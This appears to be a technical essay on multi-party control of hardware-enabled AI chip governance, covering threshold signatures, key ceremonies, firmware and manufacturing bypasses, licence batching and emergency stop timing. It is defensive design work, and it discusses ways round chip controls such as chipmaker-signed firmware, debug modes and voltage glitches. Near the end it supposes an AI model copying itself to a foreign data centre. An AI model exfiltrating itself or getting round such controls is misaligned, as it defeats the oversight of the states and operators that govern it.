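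The more serious drawback for rival states is that a saboteur can stay hidden. *Mithril* (Celi, Delerue and colleagues, 2026), a plan for submitting the scheme to NIST, acknowledges that a dishonest signer can make an attempt fail without being identified. Up to half of honest attempts also fail, so a single failure is weak evidence of sabotage. Ten failures in a row would happen by chance at most once in 1,024 times, so the group would know that something was wrong but not who was responsible. It could then try different combinations of signers. Under a 5-of-7 rule, 6 of the 21 possible groups of five exclude a lone saboteur, but only one excludes two saboteurs.

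Quorus, the scheme by Bienstock and colleagues, works with any number of holders but needs far more communication. Its faster version takes 16 rounds per attempt. With 15 signers and a medium-strength version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 81 rounds on average, or 19 if the signers run eight attempts in parallel. Mithril's tests between Taipei and Virginia took about 0.2 seconds per round. At that speed, Quorus would need about 17 seconds, or 4 with parallel attempts, plus more than 80 preparatory rounds that the signers can complete in advance.

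The main objection to Quorus is its security guarantee rather than its speed. Its proof assumes that fewer than half of the signers are corrupt. If five states sign, the guarantee holds against two dishonest ones but not three, whereas a 5-of-7 rule should hold against four. In the earlier example, an attacker was about 600 times as likely to capture at least three of seven keys as to capture at least five. Mithril's proof covers any number of corrupt holders below the threshold, so under a 5-of-7 rule it protects against four.

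Other lattice schemes drop the discarding step and are much easier to split among several signers. Celi and colleagues compare Mithril with two of them, Threshold Raccoon, which takes three rounds, and Ringtail, which takes two. Both support up to 1,024 signers, but their signatures are 12 to 13 kilobytes long and would fail a standard ML-DSA check. A chipmaker could build in a different check, but this would commit the chip permanently to a scheme that NIST has not standardised.

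Mithril and Quorus both produce ordinary ML-DSA signatures, so a designer can finalise the chip's circuitry before the holders choose how to sign. If a better protocol appears, the holders can adopt it without changing the chips. A single organisation could also create an ordinary ML-DSA key and split it later with Mithril, with a small loss of security, but the other holders would have to trust that organisation to destroy its copy of the key.

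This flexibility is useful because the protocols are new. In July, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that anyone watching the messages in TALUS, another proposed threshold version of ML-DSA, could recover the private key. Niot is on the team behind Mithril, a competitor, but the flaw is mathematical and others can check it. The current TALUS proposal is dated 11 August, a month after the paper.

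### Hash-based signatures and the NIST call

Designers who do not want to rely on lattices can use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose signatures depend only on a hash function. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes long, according to Silence Laboratories, so five would total 39 kilobytes. Two older hash-based schemes, XMSS and LMS, need only about 2.5 kilobytes per signature, but the signer must record which one-time keys it has used, because reusing one can allow forgery. That is manageable for a government that signs once a year, though restoring an old backup is dangerous here too, because it can erase the record of recently used keys.

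Kondi and colleagues point out that hash-based signatures have little mathematical structure for a threshold scheme to exploit. To produce one jointly, the holders would generally have to run the hash function on secret data that none of them could see. Bienstock and colleagues estimate that running SHA-3, a standard hash function, once in this way would take millions of arithmetic steps, and a hash-based signature uses a hash function many thousands of times. A multisignature avoids this joint computation because each holder signs alone.

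Shamir's method applies more directly to another of Petrie's designs, in which a licence reveals 50 secret bits that the security block has selected. Each key holder could keep a share of every secret bit and release their shares of the selected 50 when they approve a licence. Rebuilding those 50 bits in one place does no harm, because they are the licence. The design also has no public key for a quantum computer to attack.

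NIST is collecting threshold schemes of many kinds. Teams previewed 60 entries in three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October (NIST, 2026). The entries include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), and two hash-based schemes (Haystack and TALH). The teams must next submit full specifications with open-source code and test results, but NIST planned to confirm the deadlines only after the third round.

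NIST's process may not produce a standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) says that public analysis will lead to a report on the submissions, which may recommend further steps. A chipmaker that wants to finish a design in the next year or two will probably have to choose a signature scheme without a standard. Patents could also complicate an international scheme, since PQShield, which employs several of Mithril's designers, has two pending patents on Mithril's methods.

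### Which scheme for which command

For seven holders and the thresholds suggested earlier, a reasonable choice would be:

| Command | Threshold | Signature scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a short licence | 3-of-7 | Threshold ML-DSA |
| Extend the current rules, or adjust them within fixed limits | 4-of-7 | ML-DSA multisignature |
| Stop one data centre | 5-of-7 | ML-DSA multisignature |
| Introduce new rules | 6-of-7 | ML-DSA multisignature |
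| Replace a key holder or change a threshold | 6-of-7 | Hash-based multisignature |

Most of these commands are rare and go to a whole chip or data centre, so a few extra kilobytes of signature data do not matter. A multisignature lets each government sign when it is ready, prevents a saboteur from spoiling the others' work, and shows who was responsible. These advantages matter most for a stop command, which the holders may need quickly and the data centre's owner is likely to challenge.

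Licences are the best case for a threshold signature, mainly because Petrie's blocks cannot change the keys they store. The group's membership may well change during a chip's lifetime, and new shares of the existing key would let the chip keep working. A 3-of-7 rule also suits Mithril, since each signer sends only about 200 kilobytes per attempt. But the group could not sign every licence separately. Petrie's example of a million chips involves two billion licences a day, and at two attempts per licence each signer would have to send about 800 terabytes a day, so one signature would have to cover a very large batch.

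The power to replace keys calls for the most cautious signature scheme, because the holders would need that power if another scheme failed. If someone broke ML-DSA, six holders could use their hash-based keys to instruct the chips to stop accepting ML-DSA signatures. This would work only on chips that can update their list of keys and have a second signature check built in. Petrie's blocks could not switch schemes, but Petrie recommends putting several types of block on each chip. If some blocks used hash-based signatures or secret bits, an attacker who had broken ML-DSA still could not unlock the whole chip.

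## Creating, storing and replacing the keys

With a multisignature, each government generates a private key in its own vault and publishes only the matching public key. With a threshold signature, which suits licences better, the holders create one key together. Either way, they must keep their keys secret and usable for as long as the chips last, through equipment failures, staff changes and possibly wars.

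### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer, who could keep a copy of the key, by having every holder contribute part of it. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, where shares wrap round at 11 and public values at 23, it would work like this:

1. **Choose.** Each holder secretly picks a random line. A picks 3 + 2x, B picks 5 + 9x and C picks 10 + 6x.
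2. **Commit.** Each holder publishes 2 raised to the power of both its numbers. A publishes 8 and 4.
3. **Distribute.** Each holder works out the height of its line at 1, 2 and 3, keeps its own point and privately sends the others theirs. A keeps 5, sends 7 to B and sends 9 to C.
4. **Check.** B confirms that 2<sup>7</sup> equals 8 × 4<sup>2</sup>. Both wrap round to 13, so A has sent a correct point.
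5. **Add.** Each holder adds its three points. A gets 5 + 3 + 5 = 13, which wraps round to 2. B gets 8, and C gets 25, which wraps round to 3.

A dealer would have made these same shares from the secret 7, but here nobody has calculated the 7. Anyone can find the public key by multiplying the first number that each holder published (8 × 9 × 12, which wraps round to 13). Each holder publishes a hash of its numbers before anyone reveals theirs, so that no holder can wait to see the others' numbers and then choose its own to steer the result.

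ML-DSA needs a variation that keeps the secret numbers small. Shoup (2025) presents a deliberately simple method for encrypting and checking Shamir shares. It is practical for committees of up to about 13 members that create or reissue shares only occasionally. A group of seven states would be well within that size.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, digital signatures have protected its top-level directory, the root zone, and they all depend on one private key. A subsidiary of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after this root key under the name IANA, with the help of outside volunteers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and slides by Filip, one of the volunteers, show who holds what:

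| Item | Location | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Root private key | Security devices at two sites, in California and Virginia | Staff, once three crypto officers' smartcards have activated a device |
| Smartcards | Deposit boxes at the same sites | Seven crypto officers per site, who keep the physical keys to the boxes |
| Encrypted backups of the root key | The safes that hold the devices | Staff, if they can decrypt them |
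| Shares of the key that decrypts the backups | With seven recovery shareholders | Any five shareholders together |

The devices are hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant computers that sign with a key without revealing it. They never connect to a network, and APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that they can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

The officers usually meet four times a year for a signing ceremony. Staff follow a published script on camera, and the people present compare fingerprints of the data before a device signs it. The officers insert their cards one at a time, and enough of them must stay in the room until the device is off. IANA publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, in its policy. The security comes from the locked boxes and the witnesses, so a secret PIN would add little.

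This quorum is weaker than it looks, because each HSM contains the whole root key and the operator controls the building, the safes and the boxes that hold the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on camera if the officers cannot attend in time. That may be acceptable to people who broadly trust the operator, but rival states would want to keep their keys on their own territory. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 design, came closer to this by splitting the root key into shares held by different operators.

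States could still copy the use of witnesses by letting foreign observers watch a government unpack its HSM, generate a key and seal the backups. The observers could not see inside the HSM, but their presence could make it harder for anyone to sneak a second device into the room.

### A broken safe and a pandemic

The volunteers were due to meet in California on 12 February 2020. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced that staff had found a fault during maintenance the day before and could not open one of the safes. The repair began that Friday morning. On Saturday, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) reported that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, just over three days late.

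The delay was harmless because the ceremonies take place well before anyone needs the signatures. The February 2026 ceremony, for example, prepared signatures for April to June, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. There was also a replica site in Virginia.

Two months later, the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four of them sent in the keys to their deposit boxes and staff acted as their surrogates. The ceremony still formally met the threshold of three, but one organisation now had every physical key needed to meet it. The Register (2020) reported that staff had considered drilling the boxes and that the ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April, about two weeks before the ceremony, to allow signatures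 that far ahead.

Key holders cannot sign licences in advance for Petrie's security blocks, because each licence depends on a random number that the block has only just generated. They could grant a larger allowance instead, but a power cut would erase it. A quorum that signs licences therefore needs spare equipment and deputies who can take over within days.

### An election nobody could count

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for seven board positions. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, which was meant to stop two of them from secretly reading votes. One trustee irretrievably lost their part, and the association could not find out who had won (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

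The society reran the whole election from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). This time, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, the society also introduced a fixed procedure for looking after keys, and the trustee who had lost a key resigned from the role.

If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time and the 2-of-3 rule only 0.12% of the time. In exchange for the lower failure rate, the association accepted the risk that two trustees could collude. Its members only had to vote again after the mistake, whereas the owners of chips with a permanent public key would be unable to start over.

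Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned a year earlier that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. Rehearsals help with this. If the IACR key went missing before voting opened, a test decryption would have revealed the problem while the trustees could still make new keys. The operator of the root key makes each recovery shareholder prove every year that they still have their share.

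A rehearsal for chip keys should include restoring a key from its backup, because an untested backup may not work. The rehearsal should not produce a real stop command, because somebody could copy it and use it later. The key holders could instead sign a command that works only on one test chip.

### Backups and the loss of every key

If an attacker destroyed enough licensing keys, the holders could not repair the damage by creating new ones, because each security block's public key is part of its circuitry. Under a 3-of-7 rule, destroying five keys and their backups would be enough. Bombing a vault is easier than stealing a key from it, and a country that makes little use of the chips might be tempted to destroy the keys in a war.

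Petrie recommends using HSMs, keeping encrypted backups in several places and strictly controlling access to the vaults, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The root key's operator reduces that risk by giving shares of the decryption key to outsiders. A government could similarly divide its decryption key among, say, its regulator, its central bank and an embassy abroad. Giving the shares to other key holders would be riskier, since they could combine them and gain another vote.

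Petrie also suggests a different key for each batch of chips, so that a theft exposes only part of the supply. This also limits the damage from accidental loss, provided the holders do not store all the batch keys together. If they did, a single fire could disable every batch. Separate keys cost more to manufacture, because the key is part of the circuit's physical pattern, which the chipmaker would have to change for each batch.

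### Refreshing shares

A thief could steal one share this year and another three years later. To stop the two from being used together, holders of a threshold key can refresh their shares without changing the key. Each holder picks a random line through the origin and distributes points on it as before, then everyone adds the new points they receive to their old share.

Suppose the new lines add up to 4x. The shares of A, B and C change from 2, 8 and 3 to 6, 5 and 4. Any two of the new shares still give the secret, 7, but a thief who combines A's old share with B's new one gets 10.

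If a key requires three of five shares and each share has a 5% chance per year of being secretly copied, a thief has an 8% chance of collecting three shares within five years without refreshing. Refreshing the shares every year reduces that chance to about 0.6%, assuming that the holders delete their old shares and the thief no longer has access when the new ones arrive. Refreshing does not protect against holders who have already pooled their shares and rebuilt the key.

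If one holder loses its share, the others can help it create a new one, as long as k of them still have theirs. A multisignature doesn't allow this, so a holder that loses its private key needs a new public key on every chip.

### Replacing a key already in use

Replacing a public key on devices around the world can take years. ICANN says it postponed the first change of the DNS root key from 2017 to October 2018 because many network operators had not prepared their systems.

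According to slides published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, the operator generated a key for the second change in 2023 but abandoned it because the HSM model was reaching the end of its life. It made another in 2024. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, signed with the old key, and computers that check DNS signatures could start to trust it automatically 30 days later. It began signing on 11 October 2026.

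Four days after that, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN had received reports of effects on some systems and was assessing whether the new key was responsible. The operator will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The operator's rules require staff to destroy a retired private key at each site's next ceremony after the key has been out of use for 30 days.

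Chips would be harder to move to a new key than network operators' systems. Operators want to update because their users lose service if they don't, while a chip owner may prefer the old key holders. Signing all new licences with the new keys would give owners a reason to accept the change. But a chip that has spent three years in a warehouse will trust the new list of keys only if the old keys have signed it. The key holders should therefore prepare the signed list and test it on a real chip before they destroy the old keys.

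### When a key holder leaves, collapses or is conquered

When a state leaves a multisignature scheme, any copy of its private key becomes useless once the chips have accepted an update that removes the matching public key. In a threshold signature scheme, the remaining holders can issue new shares without updating the chips, but the old shares still work with one another. In a 3-of-7 licence scheme, the departing state could still sign with any two holders who had kept their old shares. The old shares become unusable only once at least five of the seven holders have deleted them, and nobody can prove a deletion. The best available evidence is a witnessed erasure by an HSM that never exports its share.

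When a state collapses, the others may not know who has its key. IANA requires staff who lose track of a backup while moving it between sites to treat the key on it as compromised. The remaining states should likewise plan for both the possibility that an attacker uses the missing key and the possibility that nobody uses it to approve commands. Under a 5-of-7 rule, an attacker with that key might need only four more to issue a command, and if the key is withheld, two more refusals might be enough to block one.

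Conquest of one key holder by another is harder to deal with. If removing a holder takes six of seven signatures, an invader that captures a second key can block its own removal by withholding both signatures. Erasing the second key before the invader reaches it would prevent its misuse, but would leave only five other holders, one too few to remove the invader.

One solution is a separate command that suspends a key without replacing it. Five signatures could be enough, because suspending a key gives nobody an extra vote. The other five states could then at least stop the invader from voting twice. But in a licence scheme, suspending enough keys would stop the chips, so each chip should allow only one or two suspensions at a time.

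After a change of government, the new leaders usually inherit the vault and its staff. This is routine after an election but contentious after a coup. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the United Nations repeatedly postponed deciding who should represent the country. A chip has no way to check which government is legitimate, so whoever controls the vault keeps the country's vote until enough of the other key holders agree to remove it.

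### A quorum to change the quorum

In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware should be able to do, Dalrymple (2025) calls for "a quorum to change the quorum". The rules for approving updates could also be changed, so that one country or a small group could start a scheme and later admit others without replacing the chips.

Replacing a key holder has to be at least as hard as issuing any command the new key could help authorize. Suppose new rules need six of seven signatures but replacing a key holder needs only four. Four states could then replace two of their opponents' keys with their own and have the six signatures to pass any rules they liked, so the real threshold for new rules would be four.

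In a licence scheme, the same test applies to refusals. Under a 3-of-7 rule, five refusals stop the chips, so any six states able to amend the scheme could already stop them without amending it. Under a 1-of-7 rule, all seven states would normally have to refuse. But if six could amend the scheme, they could remove the seventh state's key and then refuse together. Requiring unanimous amendments would prevent this, but then losing one key would make it permanently impossible to change the membership.

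Adding members can also weaken a scheme if the number of required signatures stays the same. If three states join a 5-of-7 scheme and commands still need five signatures, the chance that an attacker captures enough keys rises about tenfold, assuming each key has the same 5% risk of capture. Two separate groups of five among the ten members could also issue contradictory commands. An amendment that adds a member should therefore also have to state the new thresholds.

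The key holders may need to make some promises that no quorum can undo. Dalrymple wants updates that irreversibly restrict future policies, so that the holders can credibly commit never to limit certain kinds of computing. Aarne and Petrie's ratchet, which lets rules become only more permissive, is a broad version of the same idea. A chip could store such restrictions in write-once memory and reject any update that conflicts with them, however many states had signed it. Checking for conflicts is easy when the restriction is a number, such as a maximum computation size that can rise but never fall, but much harder when the rules are software, because it is difficult to compare what two programs permit.

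Irreversible updates would also be useful to anyone who seized control of the scheme. Six states could expel the seventh and then permanently forbid any change to the list of holders. The scheme should therefore not allow anyone to make the membership list or the thresholds permanent, even to guarantee that the thresholds never fall. If a scheme that needed six signatures lost two of its seven members for good, the remaining five could neither issue the command nor lower the requirement.

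## Making the chip enforce the quorum

Thresholds and membership rules have no effect unless the chip applies them. It has to reject commands that are forged, out of date or meant for other chips. It also has to stop anyone, including its manufacturer, from replacing the circuit or software that counts the signatures.

### A sample command

The closest existing models for a hardware governance command are firmware manifests, the signed lists that tell a chip which software it may run. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies one for an open-source root of trust that data-centre chips can include. An order to slow one data centre under a 5-of-7 rule could use similar fields:

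| Field | Example | What the chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Live command, format 2 | It knows this format and is not a test chip |
| Action | Run at 20% of full speed | Five signatures are enough for this action |
| Chips | Fingerprint of a list of 40,000 chip numbers | The attached list matches the fingerprint and includes its own number |
| Sequence number | 1,208 | The number is higher than that of the last command it accepted |
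| Rules version | 14 | It is running version 14 or later |
| Valid | 3 to 5 March 2031 | Its clock shows a time in this period |
| Effect ends | 17 March 2031 | The date is within the limit for this action |
| Reasons | Fingerprint of the written decision | Nothing, since this field is for courts and auditors |
| Signatures | Holders 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 | At least five different current holders signed all the fields above |

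The signatures have to cover every field, because otherwise someone could attach a different list of chips to a genuine order. Caliptra covers all of its firmware by having signers sign a short header. The header contains a hash of the table of contents, which contains a hash of each piece of firmware, so changing any piece makes the signatures invalid.

The chip should copy the command into its own memory before checking it. If the command stayed in memory that the owner controls, the owner could replace it between the check and the action. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* discusses this gap and presents a working program that counts several signatures on an ordinary microcontroller, without special security hardware.

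Petrie's 2024 firmware design uses a simpler licence, containing a chip number, a licence number and an allowance, such as 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last about eight days at the A100's clock speed. Without the chip number, an owner could run thousands of chips on one licence. *Resourced Authority* proposes a licence that also specifies an AI model, a time window and a policy.

### Rejecting old commands and old rules

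A chip can detect a repeated command by its sequence number or nonce. Sequence numbers suit orders sent to many chips, because the key holders can write the order without first receiving a message from each chip. Random nonces suit licences, since the chip has to request a licence anyway.

A chip that relies on sequence numbers has to keep the last one stored even without power. Petrie suggests recording it in fuses, tiny links that the chip can blow but never restore. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. With 100 fuses and one blown per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Petrie's off-switch paper describes a block with about 2,000 fuse bits, enough for a daily licence over the same period. The advantage of sequence numbers is that nobody has to trust a random-number generator.

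The expiry date stops the chips from carrying out an order that is delivered too late. Suppose the key holders sign an order to slow a data centre, then settle the dispute before anyone delivers it. The chips have not received that sequence number before, so without an expiry date they would still accept the order months later.

Rollback protection can use fuses too. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how a chip compares the version of its software with a counter that can only go up. Caliptra has 128 fuses for its version number, plus one that turns the check off. In a chip under a quorum's control, nobody should be able to blow that last fuse. Rollback protection also prevents the key holders from returning to earlier rules if new ones prove faulty, so they would have to reissue the old rules under a higher version number.

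### The guarantee processor and its clock

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor would make these checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the processor should have a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. Ideally, it would also be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could check what the AI chip reports.

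An owner can load an update by any convenient route. The guarantee processor counts the approvers' signatures, checks that the version number has not gone down, and starts timing the new version's lifetime.

Owners can ignore an update until their current version expires. To shorten that delay, each operating licence could specify the oldest version it permits, so a chip running an older one would have to update before using the licence. An owner could still delay for up to three months if licences lasted that long.

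Shorter licences must be delivered more often, which is awkward for a data centre without an outside connection. *Technical Options* suggests a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, so that licences could come in without any risk of secrets going out. But this would not work with Petrie's security blocks, which have to send out a nonce before they can receive a licence.

An owner who could stop the clock could keep an old version running indefinitely. Counting the chip's operating cycles avoids the need for a clock, but owners could save up unused cycles, so the authorities would need reports on how much each chip had run.

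A chip could also check its clock against outside sources. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental internet protocol in which a device sends a random number to several time servers, and each signs a reply containing the current time. The random number proves that the reply is new. The chip's owner could delay a reply, but the chip could ignore any that took more than a minute by its own count.

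### When key holders sign two versions

All the approvers might agree to stricter rules in version 15 while some of them secretly extend version 14 for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie's three remedies, introduced earlier, all have limits.

Requiring more signatures for an extension means more approvers have to take part in the deception, but it also makes a legitimate extension easier to block.

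In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which version it is running. This needs rollback protection, because otherwise an owner could install version 15, obtain the statement and then go back to version 14. But rollback protection also gives each state a reason to update last, because a state that waited until its rivals had installed version 15 would be the only one still able to break the new rules. Expiry dates limit how long a state could wait.

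The third remedy is a secure processor that holds an approver's key and refuses to sign conflicting versions. It would have to catch a conflict whichever signature came first. For example, if an approver had already extended version 14 until September, the processor should refuse to sign a version 15 that took effect in March.

Backups are harder to handle because an approver with the same key in two processors could sign version 15 with one and the extension with the other. *Technical Options* notes that proving an update was never signed would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key. The approvers would therefore have to declare all their backups, and a replacement processor would need the latest record before it signed anything.

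### The chipmaker's key

A modern chip starts up in stages, and each stage checks the signature on the next. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the process for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. A security processor starts from permanent memory and verifies a small piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main firmware.

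In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chipmaker's signature prevents the owner from changing it. But the chipmaker, or a thief with its private key, could sign firmware that contained different public keys or did not check licences at all, and every chip would accept it as genuine. An employee could achieve the same result by hiding a change in an official release.

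The most serious way around the quorum is through the firmware beneath the signature check. If the chipmaker alone can sign that firmware, it could override the quorum even if seven governments guarded their keys perfectly. The company's own government could also order it to do so.

The arrangement is common because most products do not need protection from their own manufacturer. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, one start-up stage checks the owner's keys. A new version of that stage needs only the signature of the company that created the chip, according to documentation from Open Secura.

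Tolkachev conceded a similar weakness when an audience member asked what would stop newly approved firmware from overwriting the keys. Firmware with enough privileges could overwrite them on the microcontroller used in the demonstration. Tolkachev had assumed that the vendor and the maintainers wanted the same thing, but rival states need a chip that works without that assumption.

One solution is to require the quorum's signatures on all firmware that could affect the check. Caliptra already verifies both the manufacturer's and the chip owner's signatures on its firmware, and a designer could give the owner's role to the quorum. The manufacturer could no longer bypass the key holders, but it could block a security fix by refusing to sign. Removing the requirement for the manufacturer's signature would prevent this.

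The signers also need to know what they are approving. In Tolkachev's release procedure, the maintainers freeze the source code, build the firmware with a process that always gives the same result, and each sign it independently. A government could build the firmware the same way and compare fingerprints, but only if it had the source code, which chipmakers usually keep secret. FlexHEG partly avoids this problem by putting the checks in a separate open-source processor. If everything going in and out of the AI chip passes through that processor, the chip's own firmware can stay secret.

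Petrie's security blocks go further because their checks are fixed circuits with no firmware to replace. Someone with the chipmaker's firmware key therefore can't change the checks, but nobody can fix a flaw in them either.

An auditor should look for other ways around the check too:

- **Debugging modes.** Engineers use these to inspect a faulty chip. Caliptra erases its secrets before it allows full access, but a governed chip would also have to stop doing AI work.
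- **Settings.** Nvidia's chips have an interface for changing some settings without new firmware. None of those settings should be able to affect the quorum.
- **Voltage glitches.** A disturbance in the power supply at the right instant can make a chip accept a bad signature. Repeating the check makes this harder.

### Permanent, spare and replaceable keys

The designer also has to decide whether anyone can change the public keys after the chip leaves the factory. Petrie makes them part of the circuit, partly because keys written in after manufacture could be wrong, by accident or on purpose. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* instead lets a device accept new owner keys if either the chip's creator or the current owner endorses them. That rule would defeat the purpose of a quorum, because the chipmaker could endorse a new set of key holders by itself.

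Caliptra offers a compromise in which the manufacturer can list up to four public keys of one common type, and the chip stores a fingerprint of the list in fuses. If a thief steals the first private key, blowing another fuse cancels that key and the chip uses the next one. With seven key holders and four keys each, a chip would need a list of 28 keys, plus 28 fuses to cancel them.

| | Permanent keys | Spare keys | Replaceable keys |
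|---|---|---|---|
| A holder loses its private key | The holder's vote is gone for good | The holder uses its next key | The quorum approves a new key |
| A new state joins | Impossible with a multisignature | Possible only if the factory reserved keys for it | The quorum approves its key |
| Main danger | The chip outlasts its keys | A thief finds the spares stored together | Someone takes over the replacement process |

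Spare keys suit stop commands and licences because they cover the most likely accident without letting anyone add a new signer. Replaceable keys make more sense for a scheme that expects to admit new members. The chip would then have to enforce the six-of-seven threshold suggested earlier for replacing a key holder, with no exception for the manufacturer.

### Checking what the factory makes

A chipmaker that cannot bypass the quorum with firmware might still build a bypass into the circuit. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each major bloc in the factory and locking some machines so they can make only the approved design. A different organisation would test the finished chips. Randomly assigning chips to test sites and customers would stop a saboteur from choosing where the altered ones went.

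Inspectors would also thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. The chance is over 99.99% for 10,000 altered devices, but about 10% for 100.

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a plan to equip a large secret data centre, but it is poor protection against the theft of an AI model, which might require only one altered device. These figures also assume that the tests would reveal the alteration. Aarne and Petrie suggest reserving the most expensive step, detailed imaging of the circuit, for part of the sample. If inspectors imaged one sampled device in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall to about 10%.

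A chip could contain duplicate processors made by rival blocs and compare their outputs before acting, which would reduce the need to trust any one factory. But with two processors, if the chip locks down whenever they disagree, either bloc can disable it by building a processor that disagrees on purpose. *Technical Options* suggests three processors with a majority vote, which is in effect a 2-of-3 quorum of manufacturers inside the chip. One saboteur would then be outvoted, though two working together could approve a forged command.

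The circuit that compares the results needs protection too. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several enclosures around it, each from a different bloc. They also consider having each bloc build the security equipment for its rival's chips, since the builder would have good reason to make that equipment hard to defeat. This could work for the enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, where a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

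### Two billion licences a day

Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each requires two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie does not say how a quorum would sign that many. The estimates below are new calculations from Petrie's assumptions, not published results.

A hash tree would let one quorum signature cover a batch of nonces. The authorizer's computer hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. The quorum signs that final hash. To check its licence, a block recalculates the final hash from its own nonce and one neighbouring hash from each level, then checks the signature.

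Each level doubles the capacity, so 31 levels hold 2.1 billion nonces, enough for a full day. Those 31 hashes would take just under a kilobyte. Ladd and Dansarie use the same method to answer many time requests with one signature, and allow up to 32 hashes per reply.

Smaller batches need fewer hashes but more signatures:

| The quorum signs every | Licences in a batch | Hashes per check | Quorum signatures per day |
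|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 billion | 30 | 2 |
| Hour | 83 million | 27 | 24 |
| Minute | 1.4 million | 21 | 1,440 |
| Second | 23,000 | 15 | 86,400 |

The interval between signings matters most after a power cut, when every block has a new nonce and no allowance. If the quorum signed every 12 hours, a data centre that had just missed a batch would sit idle for half a day.

Batches would also reduce the data crossing the data centre's boundary. A chip could combine its own 1,000 nonces, which takes 10 of the levels, and send out one 32-byte hash instead of the roughly 10 kilobytes that Petrie expects. With 12-hour batches, it would need only 20 more hashes and one ML-DSA signature in return, or about 3 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 megabytes if every block had its own signature.

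Each block would have to enforce the exact number of levels. Otherwise an owner could build a larger tree that includes nonces from smuggled chips and present its final hash as if it came from a single chip.

Before signing the final hash, each key holder should check the list of chips it covers, because the person who assembled the batch could have added chips that nobody approved. With one hash per chip, the list for a million chips is only 32 megabytes, so each holder could check it and rebuild the upper part of the tree in seconds. A separate tree for each data centre would also help, because a government that objected to one data centre could withhold its signature for that tree without delaying the others.

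### Letting a server sign

People cannot approve a batch every minute, so the holders might let a server sign for them. In Ladd and Dansarie's protocol, the operator of a time server keeps its long-term key offline and uses it to sign a certificate that makes a temporary key valid between a start and end time. The server signs its responses with the temporary key. A quorum could similarly sign a certificate for a server's temporary key once a month, and the server could then authorize chips to restart within seconds of a power cut.

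For that month, however, the server would have the power of a key holder under a 1-of-1 rule. Anyone who broke into it could license chips that the quorum wanted to stop. The country hosting the server could switch it off, and chips everywhere would stop when their allowances ran out. The holders could not reliably cancel the certificate early, because a chip's owner could block the cancellation.

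The danger could also last beyond the month, because Petrie's blocks have no clock and could not detect that a certificate had expired. A thief who stole the server's temporary key could keep using it with the expired certificate for as long as the chips lasted.

A safer arrangement is for each holder to run its own server, which automatically signs licences for data centres on a list approved by its government. Officials would make decisions only when the list changed, and a licence would still need signatures from three of the seven holders. But all seven keys would be on networked machines. If this doubled each key's chance of capture from 5% to 10%, the chance that an attacker could issue licences would rise from 0.38% to 2.6%. A single shared server with the same weakness would have a 10% chance of capture.

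## How long an emergency authorization takes

Servers can renew routine licences in seconds, but in an emergency people have to make a decision. Suppose an AI company's model copies itself to a data centre abroad. To stop the chips there, someone has to detect the problem, find the chips, persuade enough key holders to act, collect their signatures and deliver the command to the chips, which then have to carry it out. A single authority would also have to do most of this, so requiring several signatures mainly adds to the time spent persuading people.

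Detection could easily take longer than everything else combined. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give a company 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. A quorum that needs five hours to agree adds little to a delay that long. In Hall's article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute consider better monitoring the key to catching incidents before they get out of control.

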